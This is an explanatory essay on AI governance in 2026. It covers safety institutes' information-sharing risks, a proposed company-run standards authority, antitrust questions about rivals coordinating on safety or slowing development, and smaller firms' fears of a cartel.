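One risk to the institutes is that companies will stop trusting them. Companies often give them access voluntarily, and may share less with an institute that has passed on their secrets. The institute may not even know what to ask for. Leaks are the other main risk. To find out whether a model can help with a weapon, testers have to get it to show the dangerous behaviour, so a full account of their method would be useful to someone who wanted that help. Leaked results could also point rivals towards research they would not have thought promising. Thurnherr also mentions some smaller drawbacks, such as the possibility that if every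 institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same fault.

Her categories are sensible defaults, and she expects to have to revise them. In particular, losing companies' trust will be less of a concern if the law gives institutes a right to the information. The weakest point is that she sorts information mainly by type, though who needs it often matters more. She puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies in the most restricted group because they could reveal weaknesses that would help someone steal a model. But if an incident spreads to another country's computers, that country needs the details to protect itself. Her exception for trusted allies would allow an institute to share them but not require it to.

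### A standards body run by the companies

By the summer of 2026 the heads of the three leading companies all wanted some outside check on the most powerful models, but they differed over who should run it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the one that regulates American aviation. Sam Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States. Demis Hassabis proposed a body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, like FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

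Hassabis's idea progressed furthest. In August, executives from several companies met White House officials to discuss a framework for reviewing models before launch. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) notes that there was no plan to publish the details, although the meeting followed incidents that had alarmed the public. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They hoped to launch the authority by early 2027.

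The fullest public description of the plan is in Chinese, in 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to 李, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself, which a government centre already does. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

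The incidents of 2026 showed that each company decided for itself what to announce and when. Common reporting rules could solve this problem, but the companies with the most to report would also be writing the rules. Nobody has yet explained how the body would enforce them or whether the public would see the reports.

### Whether competitors may legally cooperate

The Sherman Act, an American competition law, forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that exchange lists of jailbreaks are not restricting what they sell. But if they agree to hold back their next models for six months, customers get less than they otherwise would, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see this as an agreement to limit output or slow innovation. A statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

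This may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called on companies to work together to slow the development of the most advanced models. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* quotes him as writing that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver" for safety discussions. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the companies did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety, and compared their talks to cooperation between airlines (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). Lehane is probably right that companies can exchange warnings and testing methods without a waiver, but Amodei has good reason to worry that an agreement on pace would need one.

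Officials have mostly sided with OpenAI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement under which companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement is a good precedent for the Forum's exchange of vulnerabilities, but it does not settle whether rivals may discuss their speed of development, their models' abilities or their release dates.

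The information rivals would need to share to make a joint slowdown work is also the kind that raises the most suspicion under competition law. In models where rivals can respond to one another, each holds back only because it can see that the others are doing so. To check this, a company has to know how advanced its competitors are and what they plan to release, which a cartel would also want to know. An outside body could collect this information and tell members only whether everyone was keeping to the agreement. This would reduce the risk of collusion on other matters, but the agreement to slow down would still need legal protection.

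Uncertainty about the law can prevent even legal cooperation. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies, and notes that Anthropic asked the government for guidance in 2024. The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly.

Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from their models. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill before further negotiations. It would cover much the same information as the Forum's agreement and its exchange on copying, so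 it would mostly make existing practice legally safer. It would not clearly protect an agreement to slow down. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had by October asked both Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would protect such an agreement.

### The fear of a cartel

Smaller companies suspect that larger ones are using safety as an excuse. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails and the argument is about who writes them and whose interests they protect.

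Rules can favour large companies even if the people who write them are sincere. A $20 million audit is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. According to 李, Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, which would spare them the cost for now. But if their models later crossed the threshold, they would have to meet standards that their competitors had written without them.

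Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", but that commercial considerations mattered too. Suspicion of commercial motives is a good reason to give smaller companies and independent experts votes on any standards, and to publish the reasons for each rule, but not to stop companies from warning one another about vulnerabilities, since such warnings raise nobody's costs.

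On 29 September six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It says they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" for safety. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this sentence could in effect serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. The accord may make federal officials less likely to object to the meetings, but it is not a statute, so it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing. It also has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't require the companies to tell the public what they discuss.

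In November ten AI companies and six countries backed another voluntary declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to give early warnings, disclose their models' capabilities and risks, and allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Cohere, whose chief executive had complained of a cartel two months earlier. Cohere was evidently willing to accept disclosure duties when governments and smaller developers also took part. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the governments of the United States, China and Australia. It is still unclear who would enforce the promise of early warnings.
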